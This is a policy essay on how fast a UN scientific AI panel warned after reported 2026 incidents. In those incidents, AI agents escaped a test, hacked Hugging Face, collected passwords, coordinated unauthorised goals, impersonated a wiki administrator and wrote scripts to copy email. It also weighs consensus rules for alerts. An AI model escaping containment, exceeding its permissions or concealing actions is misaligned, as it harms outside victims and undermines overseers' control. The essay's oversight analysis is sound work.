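OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July, the date on its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) also gives the day as Tuesday, which was the 21st. Other sources give 20 July, the day OpenAI's staff linked the break-in to the company's own agents.

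| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds details and corrections | 17 |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports its own incident | 24 |
| 5 August | OpenAI executives describe how the agents exchanged messages | 25 |
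| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | 46 |
| 21 September | The AI Panel publishes its brief | 72 |

The Panel's speed is best measured from 21 July, when the public learned the key facts: a leading company's AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked an outside company. On 16 July, people knew only that AI agents had attacked a company. Hugging Face's staff suspected that somebody was using either a commercial model whose safeguards had been defeated or an open model without any. If the Panel had published that week, it would probably have warned about criminals. Its members would also have had to consider whether the attacker was a state's armed forces, which would have put the matter outside their mandate.

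Much of the important detail came out after the disclosure. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The next day, the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face released a 23-page report in late July, and the detailed evidence about the agents' reasoning came out on 26 August.

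Of the 62 days, 36 came before the detailed reports and were largely beyond the Panel's control. The 26 days after the reports are the best available measure of the Panel's own speed, although its members may have started drafting earlier.

### Who published sooner

Hugging Face's notice of 16 July comes close to the definition of an alert. It was short, concerned a specific danger, and included instructions for users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. Hugging Face's staff also advised other defenders to keep a capable AI model ready on their own machines, because the commercial models the staff had tried first refused to analyse records of the attack. They published the notice five days after the break-in, without knowing who was behind it.

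OpenAI was also quick. Two days after a security alert prompted its investigation, it published preliminary findings, which it said were meant to help defenders. But this first statement was incomplete. It described one of the models involved as an "even more capable pre-release model", and a week later OpenAI clarified that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A panel that relied on the first statement might have told governments that OpenAI was about to release a model that had just hacked a company.

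OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motives also changed. In July it attributed the attack to an extreme focus on finding solutions to the test. By late August its investigators had found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed. Some continued for days because they wrongly believed the automated grader would also check how they had found it. Other agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gaining access and collecting passwords for the group.

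A brief written in July would have been accurate about the break-in but missed much of what makes the case important, because public evidence that agents were taking on new goals from one another was thin until August. That behavior is a more serious concern for human control than cheating on a test, which is a familiar fault in AI systems.

The fastest report from a public body came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI ran a cyber evaluation from 25 to 28 July, within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

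AISI published a blog post and the technical report on 4 August (RANE, *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity*, 2026), seven days after the last run. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute warned of "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and said the activity was more severe than it had anticipated.

AISI took a week and the Panel took 62 days, but AISI had run the test itself, so its staff had the records from the start. They also didn't need agreement among 40 people in different countries. The useful comparison starts from when the Panel had detailed evidence. The Panel took 26 days from that point, almost four times as long as AISI.

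The outside investigation was small relative to its influence. Two people from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is also on Redwood's website, covers the period from 26 June to 13 July. It was published on the same day as OpenAI's own report, four weeks after OpenAI announced the investigation on 29 July.

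METR has since argued for independent investigations of this kind whenever AI agents misbehave seriously. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

By the end of August, others had already drawn the most alarming conclusion. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. One of the investigators used the same phrase that week in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one we get. Readers who followed AI closely would have learned little about the incident from the Panel in September. The Panel contributed the judgment of experts from every region, appointed by the UN General Assembly, who had examined the evidence and thought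 the worry was justified.

### How the Panel saved time

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an "advance unedited version", a label that UN bodies use for texts they release before editing is complete. According to the brief's web page, updated versions will appear at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. IPBES had saved time in a similar way by launching its pandemic report as plain text.

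Releasing an early version makes sense if somebody then revises it. At the end of September the page still had only the first version, and the Panel appears not to have published a revision or a second brief by December. It may have found nothing that needed correcting. A later correction would also reach few of the warning's readers, because most people who read a warning do so in its first few days.

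The members also saved time by choosing a narrow subject. A brief on one incident didn't need a scoping meeting, and other people had already done the investigating. The members drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's findings and wider research. They built on their preliminary report to explain how training can produce unwanted goals, and they adapted some material from a paper by two members. The brief is therefore another case in which a panel was quick because most of its evidence was ready.

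The Panel probably timed the release for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. World leaders were arriving in New York, and the general debate opened the next day. The Panel also offered members for interviews throughout the week. We can't tell from outside whether this deadline sped up the work or whether the members had finished earlier and waited for the leaders to arrive. A wait of a few days would have been reasonable for a warning to governments, but a warning to engineers would have needed to go out as soon as it was ready.

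The preliminary report had shown that the Panel could work quickly to a fixed date. The members first met on 3 March, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded, confirms they released the report on 1 July, 120 days later. In that time they also had to settle their priorities and working methods and form working groups, as Guterres had asked. Drafting took about a month and a half, leaving roughly two and a half months for everything else.

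The Panel could skip that preparation in September, but the 120 days and the 62 days measure different things. The members knew in March that they had to finish before July, but they could not have known then that they would need to write about the Hugging Face incident.

The incident also came at almost the worst time for the Panel. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, governments were due to discuss the preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the agents reached Hugging Face four days later. The first full annual report is for the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, according to CADE, which follows digital policy. Without the power to publish briefs, the Panel could only have revised the preliminary report in the meantime. According to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*,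 the Panel will update that report during the year. But a revised section in a report of nearly 60 pages would have attracted less attention than a separate brief.

### What the members concluded

The Panel defines loss of control as a situation where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By this definition, the July incident was at most a temporary and partial case, because OpenAI eventually stopped the agents. The members were more interested in whether the same causes could produce something worse.

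In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must have a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended, it must be capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment must allow it to do so. Researchers had discussed these conditions for years, and Bengio said all three had now come together in a real system instead of a laboratory.

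The brief's main argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In the first, an AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and developers can often reduce such mistakes by making it more competent. In the second, a system works effectively towards the wrong goal, so more competence makes matters worse. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes from the brief, the members explain that better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour. They treat the incident as a documented example of the second kind.

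If they are right, developers can't assume that the problem will fade as models improve, because more capable agents would be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they had done.

The members acknowledge a less worrying explanation, which they call the default interpretation. In this view, OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, and its safeguards had not kept up with its models. The brief lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response. If this explanation is right, companies could prevent most similar incidents by securing their test systems properly.

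The more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Some of OpenAI's evidence supports this. Its staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident, and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent as training went on. In one logged passage, an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the agents continued over the following days.

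This evidence is limited because OpenAI looked for these patterns after the incident, using monitoring tools it had improved with hindsight, and it claims only that training "may have contributed". The behaviour was also concentrated in unusual circumstances. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents seem to have become most reckless when a task looked impossible and they had no acceptable way to give up. Better test design might therefore remove much of the problem, but people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use, often without knowing it.

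The two explanations are compatible, and the members don't choose between them. Weak security gave the agents the opportunity, and training may explain why they took it. The distinction matters because stronger barriers will help only while agents can't get around them. The press release made this point more bluntly than a scientific panel usually would, saying that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

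The members also warned that a failure at one company can affect other companies and countries, and that nobody sees enough incidents alone to spot every new pattern. AISI's experience in July fits this view. Agents built by two rival companies attacked outsiders during AISI's tests, days after OpenAI had reported something similar. OpenAI's staff could not have found that pattern in their own records.

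### Why there is no probability, date or recommendation

The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

The Panel had good reason to leave out a number. One incident can't establish how often such incidents occur, and a severe loss of control has never happened, so its frequency can't be calculated from past cases. Experts also disagree widely, so a figure agreed by 40 people could have looked much more certain than it was. If that figure had later seemed absurd, the Panel would have lost some of the trust it depends on.

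An official deciding whether to act needs at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is. The brief gives some information about the harm a warning might prevent, but almost none about its probability. The panel's members could have given a probability range, or described which abilities would make the danger much more likely, without predicting a date.

More modest numbers were available. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (about 8%). AISI was testing a few models on hacking tasks with some safeguards disabled, so the rate gives an idea of how often agents overstepped under those conditions, but it would be a mistake to apply it to ordinary use. It also isn't the probability of losing control of AI. Other laboratories could repeat the measurement.

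The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity and presents them as options for decision-makers. It makes no recommendations because the Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. It offers security engineers less immediate advice than the notice Hugging Face published two months earlier.

In practice, findings were hard to keep separate from advice. Panel member Qinghua Lu wrote in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The news agency dpa-AFX then ran the story under the headline *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Readers of that headline would have thought the Panel had recommended something. The members kept to their mandate in the brief, but they can't rely on its neutral wording to protect them from political objections once journalists have summarised it.

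### Too late for the incident, possibly early for later systems

An alert has to come while there is still time to act. The Panel's brief clearly came too late to help limit the damage from the July incident. OpenAI began shutting down the agents' runs on 19 July, 64 days before the Panel published, and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before that.

A warning from the Panel in late July would probably have told other organisations testing similar agents little they didn't already know. AISI began its evaluation four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Newspapers around the world had covered the story by then, so its staff had public warning that agents could escape from tests, yet its agents still attacked outsiders. AISI would have needed better containment, which a UN statement could not have provided. The Panel's delay therefore probably did little harm in this case, because the companies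 had raised the alarm themselves.

The brief can be read more favourably as a warning about systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Far more organisations could then run such agents, many with smaller security teams than OpenAI's. If the serious danger is a year or more away, 62 days is a small part of the time available. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow by about 20 to 40% in two months.

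This reading also fits what the Panel has written about its purpose. According to beSpacific's *UN*, a summary of the preliminary report, the Panel is concerned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. It is sensible to respond with a brief that explains a dangerous mechanism after it first causes serious concern and before a worse case occurs. That same Monday, 22 countries signed a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, so at least some governments were ready to discuss the subject.

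Nobody can yet check whether the brief was early. When the famine system issued its alert for Gaza in July 2025, its experts could compare the warning with measurements less than a month later. The AI Panel named no date and no probability, so even in several years people may disagree about whether it was right. The brief will look farsighted if a disaster occurs, but otherwise its supporters can argue that companies improved their safeguards in time, and its critics that the danger was never close. A list of observable signs that the danger was growing, such as agents evading safeguards that their developers had specifically strengthened after July, would let both groups test their claims.

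The Panel could have published an alert in July and its argument about training in September. AISI's evaluation ended on 28 July, and by the next day OpenAI had corrected its account of the models involved and Hugging Face had published its longer report. The Panel could have issued a one-page alert on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, stating that agents under test had attacked an outside company without human direction, that the cause was unknown, and that similar agents elsewhere might do the same.

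## Whether the need for consensus weakens a warning

Forty experts who have to agree on a one-page alert may take too long or settle on something milder than most of them believe. Government delegates who approve a text line by line can also delay or soften it, because a sentence about climate or AI may put their country at a disadvantage in the next negotiation. Nearly all the evidence about both groups comes from climate and ozone science, where researchers can compare old reports with earlier drafts and with what happened later.

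### Caution among experts

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, although sceptics often accuse them of exaggeration. The paper called this understatement "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they ask for stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures in IPCC reports.

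Fear of political attack can explain some of this, but probably not all. In the 1980s no industry or government had a stake in whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, yet many geologists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too dramatic.

The clearest example in an assessment is the IPCC's 2007 estimate of sea-level rise. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than computer models predicted. If the sheet broke up, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. The IPCC could have used the models with a caveat, set several rough estimates side by side, or called its own figure a probable minimum. It instead assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the current rate, and calculated the rest of the estimate.

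The IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, and noted what the range left out. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had, which may be true. But a planner who copied only the range from the summary would have prepared for 59 centimetres at most.

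The choice also delayed the warning. Other researchers were already working on rough ways to estimate the missing ice loss, and the IPCC team had seen some of the results, but the papers missed the deadline. The next full assessment of the physical science came out in 2013.

If experts usually err on the side of least drama, their old projections should turn out too low, and some did. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report. But the first IPCC assessment, from 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and the next three were about right on temperature. The studies that Brysse and colleagues collected also share much of their data, so they provide fewer independent tests than they seem to.

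The IPCC's sea-level projections have done better in more recent tests. In 1996 it projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly offset that one. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found good agreement over 96% of the ocean's area, though the projected rise from added water, chiefly melting ice, tended to be too high.

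Evidence also comes from the IPCC's choice of words. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted the terms for confidence and likelihood in the physical-science volume of the fifth assessment. They called its tone "remarkably conservative", with an average confidence of medium. But the count doesn't show whether the IPCC should have been more confident, because medium confidence is correct on some questions.

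Panels have estimated the likely course of events quite well but have had more trouble with poorly understood processes that could make things much worse, which are the usual subject of an alert. The record doesn't support the broader claim that panels generally underestimate danger. The false date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers, for example, overstated the danger.

### What governments change

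Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) examined whether delegates cut whatever they dislike when they go through a summary line by line. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, they compared the drafts governments first received with the texts they approved, for all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments.

Every summary became longer, by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment the average grew from about 8,300 words to 10,500.

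For one of the eight, the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change, the team classified all 886 revisions by purpose. The scientists made 598 of them before the session, after reading governments' written comments, and these mostly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the session. Policy relevance rose from 6% of the purposes before the session to 15% during it, while scientific rigour fell from 18% to 10%. The revisions made in the session were a third of the total but accounted for nearly half of the added length, because delegates wanted more explanations and examples.

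Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about warnings. The team sorted revisions by purpose and did not record whether each one made a finding stronger or milder. The team also included two insiders, Christopher Field, who had co-authored the 2014 volume, and Katharine Mach, who attended the session. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Field told a reporter that the approved summary was "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", but a summary can be consistent with the science and still omit what matters most to a reader.

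Controversy alone did not usually lead to cuts. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and other large developing countries opposed a passage on cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide that people have released over time. Because that total largely determines how much the planet warms, the passage implied a limit on what anyone could still emit. According to *Changing climate change*, it was reportedly the last part of the summary that delegates approved. The passage's drafters had expected resistance and made sure they could support each sentence. During the approval process, it grew from 145 words to 275.

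By contrast, the 2014 summary on mitigation (ways to cut emissions) lost three figures and ten further panels after delegates couldn't agree on charts that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group responsible, regretted the lack of wider agreement, particularly on how well past climate policies had worked. But he denied that policymakers had taken over the text, according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

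Delegates also failed to agree that year on material about the danger itself. Mach and colleagues recorded that an entire box was dropped from the summary of the 2014 Synthesis Report. It contained information relevant to the climate treaty's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. A similar box in the impacts summary stayed in after long discussion and grew by a third.

Disputes like the one over the emissions charts matter for AI because an alert often has to name specific companies or models. Delegates would probably approve "Agents under test have attacked an outside company." They might not approve "Agents from this American company have done so, and these two Chinese models may be next," although it would be far more useful to a security team.

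A cut would also damage an alert more than it damages an IPCC summary. Readers of the mitigation summary could still turn to the full report, because governments don't negotiate the wording of its chapters, but a two-page alert has no full report for them to consult. Additions could do harm too, since at the rates Mach and colleagues measured, they would lengthen a two-page alert by a third of a page to a full page.

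### A vote among 40 members

The AI Panel's members need to agree only with one another. In a simple model, the effect of requiring consensus depends heavily on how many people must agree.

Suppose that each of 40 members recognises a real danger with probability 0.7 and sees a danger where there is none with probability 0.3. They judge independently, and the panel issues an alert if at least $m$ of them say yes. If the danger is real, the chance of an alert is

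$$\sum_{k=m}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{40-k}.$$

Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 in the formula gives the chance of a false alarm. The first two columns of results in the table come from this formula. The last two describe a panel whose members judge independently half the time and otherwise all follow one shared source, which is as reliable as a single member.

| Votes needed | Real danger, independent | No danger, independent | Real danger, half shared | No danger, half shared |
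|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99.4% | 0.24% | 85% | 15% |
| 27 | 70% | about 0.0001% | 70% | 15% |
| 36 | 0.26% | practically 0% | 35% | 15% |

With independent members, a simple majority catches nearly every real danger and raises a false alarm about once in 400 cases. If 36 must agree, the panel almost never issues a warning, because on average 28 members recognise a real danger and it is very rare for eight more to do so by luck. Even if each member were right 90% of the time, 36 of them would agree on a real danger in only 63% of cases.

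When panel members share sources, the false-alarm rate under majority rule rises from 0.24% to 15%. A stricter rule doesn't lower it, because all 40 members vote yes when they believe the same mistaken report. The rate is 15% whether the rule requires 21 votes or 36, but requiring 36 makes the panel miss more real dangers.

The AI Panel's position is closer to the second case. Its members come from many countries and fields, but for the brief on the Hugging Face incident they relied on the same few accounts, from two companies and one outside investigation. If OpenAI's first, misleading description of the models had gone uncorrected, it could have misled all 40 members. A second source, or one member with access to the logs, would guard against such a mistake better than 15 extra votes.

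The model leaves out discussion. A member who has noticed something important can persuade the others, which makes 36 votes much easier to get. Persuasion also makes members less independent, so a confident colleague who is wrong can win them over. The figures of 0.7 and 0.3 are assumptions, and nobody has measured how well scientists recognise new AI dangers.

### When a small probability is enough

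Forecasters have a standard form of the threshold for borderline alerts, called the cost–loss rule. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, which people pay whether or not the danger is real, and $L$ the loss that acting avoids. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $pL$, so acting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

This is the earlier $C/(H+C)$ with $L = H + C$.

Suppose checking their test systems would cost companies 10 million dollars in total and would prevent an attack costing 200 million. The threshold for a warning is then a 5% chance of an attack. Scientists use much higher standards for a finding. IPCC authors call an outcome "very likely" only if they put its probability at 90% or more. Significance tests work differently, but the usual 5% level has a similar purpose. It limits how often researchers see an effect that isn't there (a type 1 error), but not how often they miss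 one that is (a type 2 error).

Requiring consensus is sensible for settled knowledge. If a false finding enters the literature, other researchers waste years building on it, whereas they can still discover a missed effect later. With an alert, missing a danger is often worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm may take each company a week to check, but discovering a missed danger later is too late to prevent the harm.

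The two rules from the voting example give very different results. Suppose that one in ten of the dangers the panel considers is real, and that each has the costs above. The expected cost per case is 20 million dollars if the panel never issues an alert and 10 million if it always does. With independent members, requiring 21 votes lowers the expected cost to about 1.1 million, while requiring 36 leaves it just under 20 million, which is hardly better than having no panel. If members share sources half the time, the expected cost is 5.3 million with 21 votes and 14.7 million with 36.

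The IPCC faced a probability of about this size in its 2007 assessment. One large computing experiment had given a chance of nearly 5% that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 8°C. Brysse and colleagues pointed out that the IPCC did not pursue the consequences much. It may have been right to doubt the result, since by 2021 it considered warming of between 2 and 5°C very likely for the same doubling. But a government that wanted to know the worst it might have to prepare for would have found little help in the 2007 report.

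### What a false alarm costs

So far $C$ has included only what people spend on precautions. Defenders of high standards reply that a false alarm does the most harm to the body that raised it, because people will be less likely to believe its next warning.

In January 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine above the Arctic. On 3 February they warned that a large ozone hole could open there that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than they expected. The icy clouds on which the reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. An editorial in *The Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. *The Wall Street Journal* called the affair another blow to NASA's credibility, and a scientist at another US agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research".

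A NASA spokesman promised that the agency would put out no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". If NASA kept that promise, the false alarm also delayed its later warnings. In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an ozone hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to those over Antarctica in some years.

WHO had a similar experience on a larger scale after it declared a pandemic of a new influenza virus, H1N1, in June 2009. The illness was milder for most people than officials had feared, and several governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. Members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of overstating the danger and of failing to disclose its advisers' links with drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of misconduct but criticised WHO for keeping the advisers' names secret and for having no consistent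 way to describe how severe a pandemic was.

WHO's declaration was correct under its own definition, which depended on how far a virus had spread, but much of the public took "pandemic" to mean that the virus was deadly. Both bodies could have protected themselves better with more exact wording. NASA could have made clear that a hole would open only if the cold lasted, and WHO could have rated severity separately.

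Some WHO advisers thought in January 2020 that it was too early to declare an emergency, but it is hard to know whether they had the criticism of 2009 in mind. People who argue from these cases also tend to overlook that a body loses credibility if it stays silent before a disaster.

The cost–loss rule can include lost credibility. If each false alarm also does damage $K$ to later warnings, an alert is worth issuing when

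$$p > \frac{C+K}{L+K}.$$

With the earlier costs and a $K$ of 50 million dollars, the threshold rises from 5% to 24%. Credibility therefore justifies much more caution than the simple rule suggests, but it doesn't justify the standard for an established finding. For the threshold to reach 90%, $K$ would have to be 1.7 billion dollars, more than eight times the loss that the alert could prevent. $K$ might be that large relative to the loss from a minor danger, but this is harder to believe for a severe one, since the main reason to keep people's trust is to have it when a severe danger comes.

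### The AI Panel's broad consensus

The AI Panel's standard of broad consensus lies between 21 votes and 36, but its members have not published a number. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised them for this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), a week after the report came out. They wrote that the General Assembly had asked the Panel to document disagreements as well as consensus, but the Panel had delivered a "smoothed broad consensus". They want it to publish its threshold, explain how it treats minority views, and set out competing positions with the grounds for each. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that first recommended such a panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea.

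They are right about the missing threshold. The evidence that the panel smoothed over disagreement is weaker, because outsiders can't tell from the report how much its members disagreed. The members may have agreed on most of it, or few may have wanted to be the lone dissenter in a new group's first publication.

The report doesn't read like a case of least drama. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways of keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Tucker and colleagues even complained that catastrophic risk gets too much prominence compared with the harm that existing systems do. The need for agreement seems to have made the warning vague but not mild. A member who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and another who thinks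 it is 50% can both accept "may", so an official applying the cost–loss rule learns almost nothing from the word.

Publishing the disagreement would give that official more information, and other bodies already have rules for doing so. In its procedures, the IPCC tells authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific support. The rules for the International AI Safety Report, on the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* page, allow dissenting views in the text if efforts to reach consensus fail. The AI Panel's members could probably decide by themselves to adopt a similar rule for alerts because, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and left its rules of procedure undefined.

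An alert could report the disagreement in one sentence, giving the number of members who support the warning and the range of probabilities they assign to the danger. In the voting example, the most likely result when a danger is real is 28 votes to 12. If members judge independently, that result is about 770,000 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, yet a panel that requires 36 votes would publish nothing. If members rely on the same sources, the vote would be much weaker evidence, but often still strong enough to meet a threshold of 5% or 24%.

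Publishing a split vote has drawbacks. A company under suspicion would quote the dissenting members. Governments and employers might press members to vote a certain way, which is a reason to publish the count without names. Readers who see a split vote may also decide to wait, even though the probability of harm already justifies acting.

A panel could avoid part of the problem by asking members whether the chance of a danger is above 5%, rather than whether the danger is real. Members who put the chance at 8%, 30% and 70% will disagree about the second question but can all say yes to the first. Suppose each member says yes with probability 0.95 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't. If members judge independently, even a rule requiring 36 of 40 votes would let through 95% of warnings about real dangers and only about three false alarms in every 100,000 cases where the danger isn't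 real. If members rely on the same sources, it would let through many more false alarms.

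## Whether a panel can learn of a danger in time

A panel can vote only on dangers that its members have heard about. If a company's AI agents get into a government website in June and the company tells nobody until September, the panel can't issue a warning in July, however fast it drafts. This suggests that access to facts matters more than drafting speed. The incidents of 2026 mostly support that argument, although in some of them the company didn't understand what its own agents had done.

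### What the Panel may ask for

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no right to see company data, incident reports or unreleased models. Its task is to synthesise existing research, and its FAQ adds only that members may "consult informally with external experts". A company does not have to answer their questions, and nobody has a duty to notify the panel of an incident.

This is a bigger handicap for AI than for climate science, where universities and public agencies do much of the measuring and publish their data. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report adds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. A UN panel with no legal powers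 is unlikely to get more than those experts do.

The most dangerous models may be the hardest to study. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds that they set themselves and that nobody outside verifies. Holding back a model protects the public, but it also keeps independent researchers from testing it, so the published studies the Panel relies on will cover it late or not at all.

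Public databases of AI incidents fill only part of the gap. One entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is dated 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. An AI system wrote it from a published article. These databases could help panel members see a pattern across many reports, but they can't include an incident that nobody has made public.

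### How long incidents stayed private in 2026

The table shows how long it took for five incidents to come out. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company disclosed or confirmed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on a Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the Australian government | 84 days |
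| OpenAI's agents impersonate the administrator of a wiki | 26 May | early September | about 100 days |
| An event at Google | May | September | 3 to 5 months |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy outgoing email | autumn | 18 November | a few weeks |

In the wiki case, agents took over an old German-language site and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Moody (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that the agents created an account with almost the same name as the administrator's, replacing one Latin letter with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical. He believes OpenAI knew about the incident many months before disclosing it.

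Some of these delays came from late discovery rather than secrecy. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised activity by agents in May, but the company understood its significance only after an audit in July. A duty to report incidents would have achieved nothing in May, because nobody at OpenAI had recognised what the activity meant. Outside inspectors reading the logs might have recognised it sooner, or they might have missed it too. Late discovery may also explain part of the delay in the Medicare and Google cases.

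The table also leaves out every incident that is still private, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests.

The Hugging Face break-in became public quickly, probably because the victim noticed it before OpenAI did. But dpa-AFX reported that some of the agents' activity took place on an OpenAI research cluster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that the agents had taken control of a large part of the company's computing, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's systems, no outside victim would have raised the alarm, and the public would have depended on OpenAI to notice and report the problem.

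The November case is more encouraging. The agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI published an account of the incident within weeks, while still unsure of the cause. It suspected a side effect of training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads.

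### Waiting time and drafting time

The delay before a panel's warning has two parts. If the facts stay private for $s$ days and the panel publishes $e$ days after they come out, the total is

$$T = s + e.$$

For the Hugging Face break-in, $s$ was 10 days and $e$ was 62, but the detailed reports weren't out yet for the first 36 of those 62 days. If those 36 days count as waiting for evidence, the Panel waited for 46 of the 72 days (64%), and its own work took at most 26. The Panel looks like the main cause of delay only if all 62 days are counted as its own work.

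Earlier disclosure matters even more when a company takes months to disclose an incident. If the Panel had started writing about the Medicare case when the Australian government found out, 84 days after the event, and had needed the same 26 days, its brief would have appeared 110 days after the event. Halving the writing time would have saved 13 days, while halving the time before disclosure would have saved 42.

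Drafting speed matters most when a developer publishes the facts immediately. Companies often release test results with a new model, so the Panel could learn of a jump in capability on the same day as everyone else. In that case $s$ is close to zero, and nearly all the delay comes from the Panel.

Access to records would not have eliminated the delay in July either. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI's staff at first misjudged the agents' motives even though they had all the records. The Panel would need people with the outside investigators' skills and free time, because otherwise none of its members could interpret the logs it had a right to see.

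### Who learns of a danger first

Developers usually learn of a danger first, unless a victim notices it sooner. Developers may share whatever information they choose with the Panel, but no rule requires them to share any.

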